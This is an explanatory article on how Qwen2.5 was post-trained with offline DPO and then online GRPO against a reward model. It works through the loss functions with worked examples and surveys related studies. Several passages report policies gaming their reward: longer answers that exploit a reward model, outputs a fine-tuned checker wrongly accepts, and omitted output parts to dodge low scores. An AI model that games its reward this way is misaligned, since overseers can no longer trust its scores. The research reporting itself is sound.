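# Qwen2.5 post-training: offline DPO, then online GRPO with a reward model

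## Preference training, reward models and Qwen's earlier recipe

Qwen2.5 is a family of large language models built by Qwen, a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team released seven of the models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. These range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Alibaba offers two more models, Turbo and Plus, through its cloud service. According to *Qwen2.5-72B*, a catalogue entry by the research group Epoch AI, the largest open model came out on September 19, 2024, and ranked sixth of 75 models at that point. It now ranks 173rd of 248.

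The Qwen2.5 technical report, published in December 2024, includes a description of post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. After training the model to imitate example answers, the developers used two stages of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how good its answers are. They first applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, to about 150,000 pairs prepared in advance. They then had the model write new answers, scored these with another model, and trained on the scores with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a query and rewards each relative to the others.

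### From imitation to preference

Post-training starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. It may respond to a question with more questions, because questions often appear in lists. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect queries with good example answers and adjust the model to give those answers a high probability. The model generates one token at a time, so the probability of an answer y to a query x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the query and the tokens before it. SFT minimises −log π(y|x), averaged over the examples.

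In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI identified two problems with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The loss doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and it pushes the model to put probability on every example, including poor ones. They instead had people compare summaries of Reddit posts and trained models on the comparisons. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. The comparison-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the advantage at 6.7 billion parameters.

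This kind of training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a query, two answers and a label marking the better answer. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The better answer is a polite apology with a new deadline, and the worse one is "Just say you were busy". Collecting such judgements usually costs less than collecting expert answers.

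In reinforcement learning terms, the model being trained is the policy, π, which assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a query x. The reference model is a frozen copy of an earlier model, often the one produced by SFT, and is used to limit how far the policy drifts. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each answer's score, β log[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)], where π_SFT is the reference model and the constant β sets the penalty's strength. If the policy gives an answer eight times the probability that the reference model does, the penalty is about 2.08β. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the answers fairly close to those the scoring model was trained on, which matters because there is little reason to trust its scores on other answers.

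### Reward models

The scoring model is called a reward model. It takes a query and an answer and outputs one number. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from an SFT model by adding a final layer with a single output. They trained it on preference pairs with what is still the standard loss:

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output of σ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeller's actual preference.

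Suppose the reward model gives the better answer 2.0 and the worse one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1.5, σ(−1.5) is 0.18, and the loss is 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, and the pairs scored in the wrong order affect the updates most.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. A score therefore means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point afterwards by shifting the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0. Both answers in a pair belong to the same query, so the loss never compares answers to different queries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, the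 difference represents the log odds that a human labeller will prefer one answer to the other. A difference of 1.5 means odds of e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1, in favour of the higher-scoring answer.

The quality of the labels limits how well these methods can work. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on only 73%. A group's preferences may not even fit on a single scale. Zeng and colleagues work through an example equivalent to one person ranking three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no assignment of scores can reproduce that cycle. Written labelling criteria presumably help by giving everyone the same things to consider, but people can still weigh them differently.

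### Who judges an answer, and who wrote it

For a task with a definite right answer, developers can replace the learned score with a checker that tests the answer directly, for instance by running code against test cases or comparing a final number with the known result. Such checks need careful design. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a mathematics checker that accepts 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. They excluded proof problems, which answer-matching can't handle, and multiple-choice problems, where a model can pick an option without useful reasoning. A checker also misses any fault it doesn't test for. Zeng and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained purely on rule-based rewards and that mixed languages in its answers.

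Training is offline when the answers come from a fixed dataset and online when the current policy generates them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) define the difference this way in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using the same loss function for both. Everything else can also stay the same, including the queries, which come from a fixed list either way.

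Lanchantin and colleagues describe the range between offline and online training with s, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. At s = 1, the newest version of the policy generates every answer, and training is fully online. If s is infinite, the generating model is never refreshed, and training is offline even though the answers come from the policy's own starting point. They call values in between, such as 10 or 100, semi-online.

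Papers use "offline" and "online" differently enough to cause confusion. Stiennon and colleagues call their setup "offline" because they sent comparisons to labellers in large batches and retrained in between, even though their policy learned from answers it had just written. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prefer "off-policy" and "on-policy" for whose answers a model learns from, and keep "offline" and "online" for whether data collection continues during training. In their terms, a run that kept adding answers from a stronger model would be online and off-policy. The algorithm's name doesn't determine whether training is offline or online either. *Humanline* (2025) lists an online version of DPO, which began as an offline method, and an offline version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older online algorithm from which GRPO derives.

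The judge is a separate choice. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) writes the reward as a single number, r(y,x), which may come from a reward model or from a verifier, another word for a checker. Developers use all four combinations of the two choices.

| | A checker judges | A reward model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Offline: answers fixed in advance | Qwen2.5's first reinforcement learning stage | Offline DPO on chat queries, Lanchantin and colleagues |
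| Online: current policy writes the answers | GRPO stage of DeepSeek-R1 | Second reinforcement learning stage of Qwen2 and of Qwen2.5 |

Lanchantin and colleagues ran all four on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. For mathematics, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. For chat, they used real users' queries and paired the answers that an off-the-shelf reward model scored highest and lowest. Online DPO beat offline DPO in both settings, by 58.7% to 53.7% on the mathematics test Math500 and by a wider margin in chat.

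*CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference training across languages, reports the opposite for one reward model used both offline and online. When the reward model labelled a fixed dataset, DPO gained roughly 0.6 over the baseline by step 200 and kept that gain. When it scored 16 fresh answers per query during training, the policy stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps moving toward features the reward model overvalues, and the live scores reward it for doing so. This is plausible but can't fully explain the result, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used an outside reward model, and online training still did better even though their policy exploited the reward model by writing longer answers. They chose which version to keep using a length-corrected score, which may have helped.

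*D2PO* (2024) points out a related weakness in most online training with a reward model. The policy generates new answers throughout training, but the preference labels usually cover answers from a fixed source, such as the SFT model. The further the policy moves from that source, the less its answers resemble those used to train the reward model.

### Qwen's recipe before Qwen2.5

InstructGPT had set a common post-training pattern of SFT, then training a reward model, then using PPO to optimize against its scores. The first Qwen models also had a reward model. According to *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the team started from a Qwen model of the same size, trained it on a vast set of comparisons, and then adjusted it using human feedback on Qwen's own answers. One test set contained answers Qwen had written before reinforcement learning, and another included answers from afterwards, a sensible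 precaution because a policy's answers change during training. In February 2024, the team reported using both DPO and PPO for Qwen1.5.

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, July 2024) describes the recipe that Qwen2.5 inherited. It begins with two epochs of SFT on more than 500,000 examples covering mathematics, code, role-play, safety and other skills. Two stages of reinforcement learning follow.

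In the first, offline stage, the developers applied DPO to a preference dataset they had compiled beforehand. For part of it, human annotators ranked answers from Qwen models of different sizes. For mathematics, the developers sampled many solutions to each problem and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. For code, they had models write both programs and test cases, then ran the programs against the tests. Similarly, for instructions with a testable constraint, such as a length limit, they had a model write a short Python function to check whether an answer complied. For safety and values, they had models produce answers that followed or broke a list of written principles.

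The second stage was online. In each episode, the current policy generated several answers to a query, and the reward model scored them. The developers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, applied DPO to these preference pairs, and began the next episode with answers from the updated policy. They used the Online Merging Optimizer to limit the alignment tax, the loss of other abilities that comes with training on preferences.

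So the two stages were not new in Qwen2.5, and neither was the use of checkers to build preference pairs.

### What Qwen2.5 changed

The SFT set grew to over 1 million examples, about twice the size of Qwen2's. The offline stage became narrower, concentrating on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a checker can pass one answer and fail another. Qwen2's prepared pairs had mixed checked answers with human rankings and safety data. The developers also listed six criteria for the reward model's labellers to follow, whereas the Qwen2 Technical Report gave none in its account of the online stage. Finally, GRPO replaced online DPO.

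The new algorithm may be the least important of these changes. GRPO does use more of the data, since it learns from every answer in the group and from the size of the gaps between their scores, whereas Qwen2's version of online DPO used only the best and worst answers and ignored how far apart they scored. But when Lanchantin and colleagues compared online DPO with GRPO, the two performed about equally well, with DPO slightly ahead. That result is suggestive at most, because they tested only one starting model, which was much smaller than Qwen2.5-72B.

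Qwen2.5's narrower offline stage makes its results harder to interpret than its predecessor's in one respect. Between the offline and online stages, the answers change from ones prepared in advance to ones generated during training, and the judge changes from a checker to a reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues could vary one of these while holding the other fixed, but Qwen2.5 changes both at once. A difference in quality after the online stage could therefore come from the fresh answers, the reward model, or both.

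## The offline stage: DPO on answers that can be checked

Qwen's developers reserved the offline stage for tasks that they expected a reward model to judge badly. The overview of post-training in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives reasoning, factuality and instruction following as examples. The detailed account covers mathematics, coding, instruction following and logical reasoning, but describes no data for factuality. The overview also describes the reward model as able to detect truthfulness, which seems to conflict with listing factuality as something it judges badly. The developers may have meant short factual questions with known answers, but they described none. The word "factuality" in the overview is therefore the only basis for crediting this stage with making Qwen2.5 more accurate about facts.

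### From queries to 150,000 pairs

The developers already had checkers from filtering the SFT data. For mathematics, they compared final answers with annotated ones. For code, they ran unit tests in an isolated sandbox. For instruction following, they had language models write small checking programs. The logic questions included multiple-choice, true-or-false and open-ended questions.

For the offline stage, the developers had the SFT model answer a new set of queries and ran the answers through the same checks. Answers that passed became positive examples, and answers that failed became negative ones. People and automated systems then reviewed the data. The developers trained the model on the resulting pairs, about 150,000 in all, for one epoch, or one pass through the data. They set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to 7 × 10⁻⁷, the same value as at the end of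 SFT.

Each pair needs one answer that passed and one that failed on the same query, so queries that the SFT model always got right or always got wrong can't have contributed. The data must therefore lean toward problems of medium difficulty for that model. A pass is also better evidence of a good answer in some domains than in others. A guess has a 50% chance of passing a true-or-false question, while a program that passes a good set of unit tests probably works. The developers did not publish how the pairs divide among the four domains, how many answers the model wrote per query, or what share of the pairs human reviewers checked.

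### Writing a program to check an instruction

Answers to mathematics problems can be checked against reference answers, and code can be checked by running tests. A short program can check whether a response follows an instruction such as "answer in under 20 characters" by counting the characters. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed how to produce such programs in bulk, using a method called AutoIF. Qwen2.5's developers cite AutoIF for their own instruction-following data.

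Dong and colleagues began with a small set of handwritten instructions, each containing one constraint, and had a language model rewrite them into many more. For each instruction, the model wrote several checking functions and several test cases. The researchers kept a function only if it ran and gave the right result on more than half of the test cases, and kept a test case only if more than half of the functions handled it correctly. The model then translated each surviving function back into an instruction, a second model compared this with the original, and the researchers discarded cases where the two contradicted each other. This step should catch, for example, a function that demands more than 20 characters when the instruction asks for fewer.

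Next, the researchers attached the instructions to real users' queries. Some combinations made no sense, such as a request for a news article in two words, so a model rated each combination from 1 to 10 for fit and they dropped any that scored below 8. For the DPO pairs, a positive answer had to pass more than half of the functions and a negative answer had to fail all of them. Leaving out the answers in between makes the labels more reliable.

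The filters removed most of the material. With Qwen2-72B generating the data, 123,000 raw items yielded about 10,000 SFT examples and 4,000 DPO pairs. Without any filters, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the data scored 44.4% instead of 46.6% on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions that a program can check. Using a stronger model, GPT-4, to generate the data made a larger difference, raising the score to 59.5%.

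These functions test only the constraint, so "I don't know." (13 characters) passes the 20-character check for any question. Human reviewers could remove such pairs if they saw them.

### The DPO loss

For a query x with a positive answer y⁺ and a negative answer y⁻, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model. The loss has the same form as a reward model's training loss, with β log[π/π_ref] in place of the score r.

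This substitution comes from the objective that online methods usually maximize, the reward minus the drift penalty of strength β. The best policy for that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r/β). Solving for r gives β log[π/π_ref] plus a term that depends only on the query, which cancels in the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the pairs, without a separate reward model or new answers.

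Qwen did not publish its value of β, so this example uses β = 0.1. Suppose that training brings the positive answer's log-ratio, log[π/π_ref], to +2 and the negative answer's to −3. The policy then gives the positive answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the negative answer about a twentieth. The log-ratios differ by 5, so multiplying by β gives a margin of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.47.

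| | Log-ratio of positive answer | Log-ratio of negative answer | Margin (β = 0.1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Positive rises, negative falls | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Both fall | −4 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

In the last row, the positive answer has become about 55 times less likely, but the loss is the same because it depends only on the gap. Both answers have lost probability, which has to go to other answers that nobody has checked.

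### When the good answer becomes less likely

Princeton researchers studied this failure in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and named it likelihood displacement. In one experiment, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They traced the problem to pairs whose two answers have similar representations inside the model. *DPO-Shift* (2025) similarly argues that when two answers resemble each other, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

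Qwen2.5's pairs look vulnerable to this because one model wrote both answers, and a right and a wrong solution to an equation may be identical up to a sign error. But Lanchantin and colleagues also paired right and wrong solutions from one model, and the probability of the right ones did not fall much during their online and semi-online DPO runs. Adding a loss term to keep that probability from falling brought no benefit. However, those runs kept replacing old pairs with new ones, unlike Qwen2.5's offline stage.

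A fall in the probability of one correct answer may also be harmless if other correct answers become more likely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that higher likelihood does not reliably improve performance. Qwen did not publish the probabilities of correct answers, so displacement in Qwen2.5 is possible but unconfirmed. The single epoch and low learning rate probably limited any displacement.

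The known remedies change the loss. DPO-Positive, one of those in the survey, adds a penalty to keep the positive answer's likelihood high. DPO-Shift multiplies the negative answer's term by a number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.5, the margins in the two trained examples above become 0.35 and 0.05, and the losses become 0.53 and 0.67, so the loss is now lower in the example where the positive answer's likelihood rises. Qwen's developers don't mention making any such change.

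### The Online Merging Optimizer

The Qwen team did guard against a different kind of damage, the alignment tax, which can include lower scores on other tasks, unexpected switches of language and much longer answers. They trained with the Online Merging Optimizer, which *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced to reduce this tax.

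SFT changes the base model's weights, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the change in every parameter, τ. During DPO, an ordinary optimizer proposes an update Δθ at each step and applies it. In the version called OnDARE, the merging optimizer instead computes

new weights = old weights + (1 − α) F(Δθ) + α F(τ)

F sets randomly chosen entries to zero. α is tiny, and a value of 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave the best average benchmark score. Each step therefore follows the preference data while also moving the weights very slightly in the direction that SFT moved them. Training stayed stable even when F discarded 99.95% of each update.

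"Online" in the optimizer's name means that merging happens at every training step, whereas offline merging combines the finished model with the SFT model once. Neither term refers to when the answers were written. Lu and colleagues tested the optimizer mainly in offline training, using DPO on a fixed set of about 61,000 pairs.

They used three models with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with AdamW, a standard optimizer, OnDARE raised the average benchmark score by 0.5, 1.1 and 1.3 points and improved the models' conversation scores. The gains were mostly outside the areas that Qwen2.5's offline stage concentrates on. Mathematics scores changed by −1.3, +0.1 and +0.1 points, and coding scores by −0.6, +0.8 and −1.3. DPO with AdamW also did little harm to begin with. It left one model's average unchanged and raised the other two, although scores in some categories fell. For Qwen2.5,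 OnDARE looks more useful for protecting general abilities than for improving mathematics, and it needs extra memory to store τ.

### Does the case for preparing pairs hold up?

The developers argue that the offline stage suits tasks that have standard answers but are hard for reward models to evaluate, because offline training lets developers prepare the training signal in advance.

The claim about reward models is plausible for a general-purpose one, but developers can train a reward model to judge mathematics. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did so for Qwen's specialised mathematics models in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, using answers that a checker had marked right or wrong. When their 7-billion-parameter model answered each test problem eight times, choosing the answer that the reward model scored highest gave an average of 68.9% on the English tests, compared with 66.2% for choosing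 the most common answer. With the 72-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller, at 70.8% compared with 70.2%. Qwen2.5's general reward model was trained partly on the offline pairs, so it presumably learned something about correctness too.

Even if reward models were useless here, training could still be online with a checker, which can score an answer the policy has just written as easily as an old one. Dong and colleagues trained this way, using their generated functions as checkers. Online DPO scored 46.6% on IFEval, against 44.7% for offline DPO, and 56.6% against 54.0% on FollowBench, which also includes instructions that simple code can't check.

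Qwen2.5-Math combined a checker with a reward model in online GRPO training. The reward was

r = σ(0.5 r_m) + (r_v − 1)

where r_m is the reward model's score, and r_v is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Since σ always lies between 0 and 1, a correct answer receives a reward between 0 and 1 and a wrong answer one between −1 and 0. Every correct answer therefore outscores every wrong one, as in this invented example:

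| Answer | r_m | r_v | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clearly explained | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Correct, badly explained | −4 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Wrong but convincing | 4 | 0 | −0.12 |

The reward model alone would have ranked the wrong answer first. The combined reward uses it only to rank correct answers against each other and wrong answers against each other. Yang and colleagues published this method in September 2024, three months before the Qwen2.5 report, so the Qwen team already knew how to use a checker in online training.

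### What preparation still buys

A better reason for preparing pairs in advance is that people can review a fixed dataset before training starts, whereas they can't review every answer a policy writes during online training. They could still review the queries, reference answers and checking programs before an online run.

Review matters because checkers make mistakes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three rule-based mathematics checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. When a checker passed an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder dataset. Rules can miss that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are equal, for example. In DPO, such a mistake can turn a correct answer into a negative example.

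The problem gets worse when answers are matrices, sets or equations. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, collected 168 cases where a popular rule-based checker disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model about whether an answer was correct. The o3 model's verdict was correct in 94% of them.

Using a language model as the checker reduces these errors, but the policy can learn to exploit it. Huang and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model online. Checking answers with rules alone raised its average on six mathematics tests from 41.0% to 55.0%, and adding a small model to recheck rejected answers raised it to 57.3%. But with some checkers they had fine-tuned for the job, the policy learned to produce patterns that the checker wrongly accepted. A fixed dataset prevents this because the policy's new answers earn no reward. This is a good reason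 to prepare pairs in advance when the checker is a model, but a much weaker one when the checker is rule-based, since rules produced most of the improvement here despite their errors.

Offline training may also work better with several goals at once. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with an offline, group-based form of DPO, starting from the same SFT model. With one main reward for search quality, the two methods differed by only 0.1 points on a standard ranking measure. With seven rewards combined, the GRPO model learned to avoid low scores by omitting optional parts of its output, while the offline method trained stably. Language models assigned most of these rewards, so the result is weak evidence about tasks with a reliable checker.

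### Checkable tasks in later Qwen models

For Qwen3, released in late April 2025, the developers moved checkable tasks into online training. They first trained the model to imitate long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and logic. They then applied GRPO to 3,995 new queries, each paired with a verifier, sampling many answers per query. This suggests they no longer saw a need to keep such tasks offline, although Qwen3's greater emphasis on long reasoning may also have favoured a different method.

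Alibaba has disclosed less about its recent flagships. It described reinforcement learning for Qwen3.7-Max only at a high level and kept the training data and methods private, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. It released the model's successor, Qwen4-Max, with closed weights in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

### Offline and online training under the same conditions

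Lanchantin and colleagues come closest to testing the choice of offline DPO for Qwen2.5, because they compare methods using the same starting model, problems and checker. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on three math tests.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
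| Semi-online DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On Math500, offline DPO improved scores a little over half as much as online DPO did. Regenerating the answers every 100 updates closed the gap. If this holds for Qwen2.5's much larger models, the developers could have gained more by regenerating their pairs a few times, and people could still have reviewed samples between rounds.

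The same researchers also tried Qwen2.5's order, training with a checker first and a reward model second. They took the model that had reached 58.7% on Math500 and continued with online DPO on chat queries, using a reward model. Its score fell to 33.3%, well below where it had started. The reverse order ended at 54.7%, and mixing both kinds of task in every batch gave 57.3%. Qwen2.5's online stage could have undone its offline gains in the same way, but it need not have, since its reward model had trained on the offline pairs and its queries included a more complex set than ordinary chat.

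## The online stage: a reward model with six criteria, and GRPO

In the online stage, the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, so the results depend heavily on which responses the labellers preferred in the reward model's training pairs.

### Six criteria, one score

The labelling guidelines in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* contain six criteria.

| Criterion | What a good answer does |
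|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Keeps to the facts and to the context and instructions, with no false or unsupported claims |
| Helpfulness | Addresses the query and follows its instructions precisely, with positive, engaging, educational and relevant content |
| Conciseness | Gets to the point without unnecessary words or overwhelming detail |
| Relevance | Relates in every part to the query, the conversation so far and the assistant's context |
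| Harmlessness | Avoids content that could lead to illegal, immoral or harmful behaviour, and promotes ethical conduct |
| Debiasing | Treats all topics fairly, without bias over gender, race, nationality, politics and so on |

Some of these overlap. Relevance is also part of helpfulness, for example, and following instructions comes under both truthfulness and helpfulness.

The criteria can also conflict. Suppose a user asks for every side effect of a drug. Answer A lists all 60 in the official leaflet. Answer B gives the ten most common, highlights three that need urgent treatment, and refers the user to the leaflet for the rest. A does better on helpfulness because it follows the instruction. B does better on conciseness and arguably on harmlessness, since a reader could easily miss a dangerous reaction in a list of 60. The guidelines discourage only unnecessary detail, so labellers would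 have to decide whether the full list is unnecessary when the user asked for it.

The developers don't say how labellers should weigh the criteria, or whether they judged each one separately. The reward model outputs a single number, so the labels determine how it trades one criterion off against another. If 70% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, the pairwise loss pushes the gap between the two scores toward log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Online training then favours answers like A every time, even though 30% of labellers preferred B.

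### The reward model's data

The queries came from open-source data and a more complex in-house Qwen set. The answers came from checkpoints (saved copies) of Qwen models that had undergone SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. The developers sampled the answers at several temperatures (temperature controls how random the answers are). People and automated systems labelled the pairs of answers, and the developers also included the pairs from the offline stage. They did not publish the number of pairs or the share that people labelled.

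Using answers from Qwen's own checkpoints was probably a good choice. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained five reward models for one 2.8-billion-parameter policy, varying how many of the training pairs the policy had written itself. The reward model trained only on the policy's own pairs ranked 66.0% of pairs of the policy's answers correctly, compared with 58.7% for the one trained on none of them. On answers from an existing dataset, the first scored 63.0% and the second 76.2%. A test on that dataset would therefore have favoured the reward model that was worst at judging this policy. Qwen2.5's mixture should help with both kinds of answer.

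GRPO then used the same queries as the reward model's training. This may help, because the reward model is probably more accurate on familiar queries, and it scores only those during this stage. But reusing the queries may also hide overfitting. If the reward model has memorised quirks of the labelled answers to a query, its scores could rise during GRPO without the policy improving as much on new queries. Razin and colleagues kept the two sets apart, using 80% of their data for the reward models and the rest for the policy.

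For Qwen2.5-Math, Yang and colleagues also took their reinforcement learning queries from the reward model's training set, but the combined reward was lower for wrong answers than for right ones even when the reward model erred. The developers describe no such safeguard for Qwen2.5's online stage. It is also unclear whether the shared queries include those from the offline stage. If they do, the reward model also scored new answers to the mathematics and coding problems that the developers considered hard for it to judge.

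### The GRPO objective

The Qwen2.5 report names GRPO without giving a formula, but the Qwen2.5-Math report gives one. Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over queries:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ wᵢₜAᵢ, clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ] − β D_KL(π‖π_ref) }

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | Number of answers per query (the group size), 8 for Qwen2.5 |
| yᵢ, \|yᵢ\| | The i-th answer in the group and its length in tokens |
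| wᵢₜ | Probability ratio: the current policy's probability for token t of answer i, divided by the probability under the copy of the policy that wrote the answer |
| Aᵢ | Advantage: the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets the same value |
| ε | Clipping range: clip moves any ratio outside 1 − ε to 1 + ε to the nearer limit |
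| β, D_KL | KL coefficient and KL divergence, which together penalise drift from the reference model π_ref |

PPO estimates advantages with a separate value model, often about as large as the policy. GRPO instead uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, which saves memory and computation.

Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in an answer with an advantage of 1.73 reaches a ratio of 1.5. The unclipped term is 2.60 and the clipped term is 2.08, and the formula uses the smaller one. Making the token more likely no longer raises this term, so the token affects the update only through the KL penalty.

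Suppose the reward model gives eight answers the scores 3, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 and −3. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is √3, or about 1.73.

| Reward | Answers with this reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.58 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.58 |
| −3 | 1 | −1.73 |

Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so GRPO makes the better half of this group more likely and the worse half less likely, whether the eight answers are good or bad overall.

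Dividing every score by ten would not change the advantages either, because the standard deviation also shrinks by a factor of ten. In the original group, the gap of 6 between the best and worst answers implies a 99.8% chance that a labeller would prefer the best one. After the division, the gap is 0.6 and the chance is 65%. GRPO updates the model equally strongly in both cases, even though the second ranking could easily be noise.

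*Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this problem "illusory advantage" and describes it in image generators. Reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores, and dividing by the small spread magnifies the differences until the generator starts exploiting them. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) likewise finds that the division preserves the sign of each advantage but produces large updates from groups with nearly tied rewards. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, but it has little effect unless the spread is similarly small.

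### Putting the most varied queries first

The developers ordered the queries by the variance of their answers' scores, from highest to lowest, "to ensure more effective learning". They don't say which model wrote those answers or whether they updated the order as the policy changed.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which removes most of the tendency for high-variance queries to produce larger updates. In any group with unequal scores, the advantages have an average square of 1, whatever the original spread (ignoring the small constant). A better reason to train on high-variance queries first is that large score differences are more likely to reflect real differences in quality. This order leaves the queries whose advantages are most likely to be illusory until last, and if training stops early, the policy is never trained on them.

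The main theoretical support comes from Razin and colleagues, who proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles the lower bound on that time.

They also tested this by training the 2.8-billion-parameter policy with their five reward models, with an artificial one that ranked every pair correctly but gave all answers similar scores, and with the true reward. The "true" reward was the output of a stronger reward model, standing in for human preferences. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy had a correlation of −0.40. The artificial model helps explain the negative correlation, because it had perfect accuracy but low variance. Accuracy still mattered, since an average of variance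 and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate, so true reward did not rise correspondingly.

These results compare different reward models, whereas Qwen2.5's developers compared queries under a single reward model. A query's scores could vary widely because the answers differ in quality or because the reward model scores them erratically, and putting high-variance queries first favours both kinds of query.

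*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead increases the variance within each group by spreading the scores as far apart as fixed limits allow, without changing their average or reversing any ranking. With limits of −3 and 3 and eight equally probable answers, the method would turn the scores in the example above into four 3s and four −3s, erasing the difference between the best answer and the next three. The paper reports faster training than with ordinary GRPO, but the method turns a graded score into nearly a pass or fail.

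Most research on choosing queries uses pass/fail rewards. If the policy answers a query correctly with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning-Zone Energy*, ranked queries by a score based on this variance, adjusted for initial difficulty and recent progress. They updated the policy on only 40% of the queries at each step and matched or beat the results of training on all of them. Yang and colleagues had earlier applied a cruder rule to Qwen2.5-Math, keeping the 66,000 queries for which 2 to 5 of 8 sampled answers were correct.

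The benefit looks smaller in a test that let each method generate the same number of tokens. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, predicted the model's success rate on 24 candidate queries at a time and trained on the six with predictions closest to 50%, plus two random ones. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of these gains.

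*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out that selecting queries also changes what the policy optimises, because some queries then count for more than others. Qwen2.5's ordering should change the objective less if training eventually covers the whole set. The developers published no comparison with a random order, so the size of any benefit from the ordering is unknown.

### One update per episode

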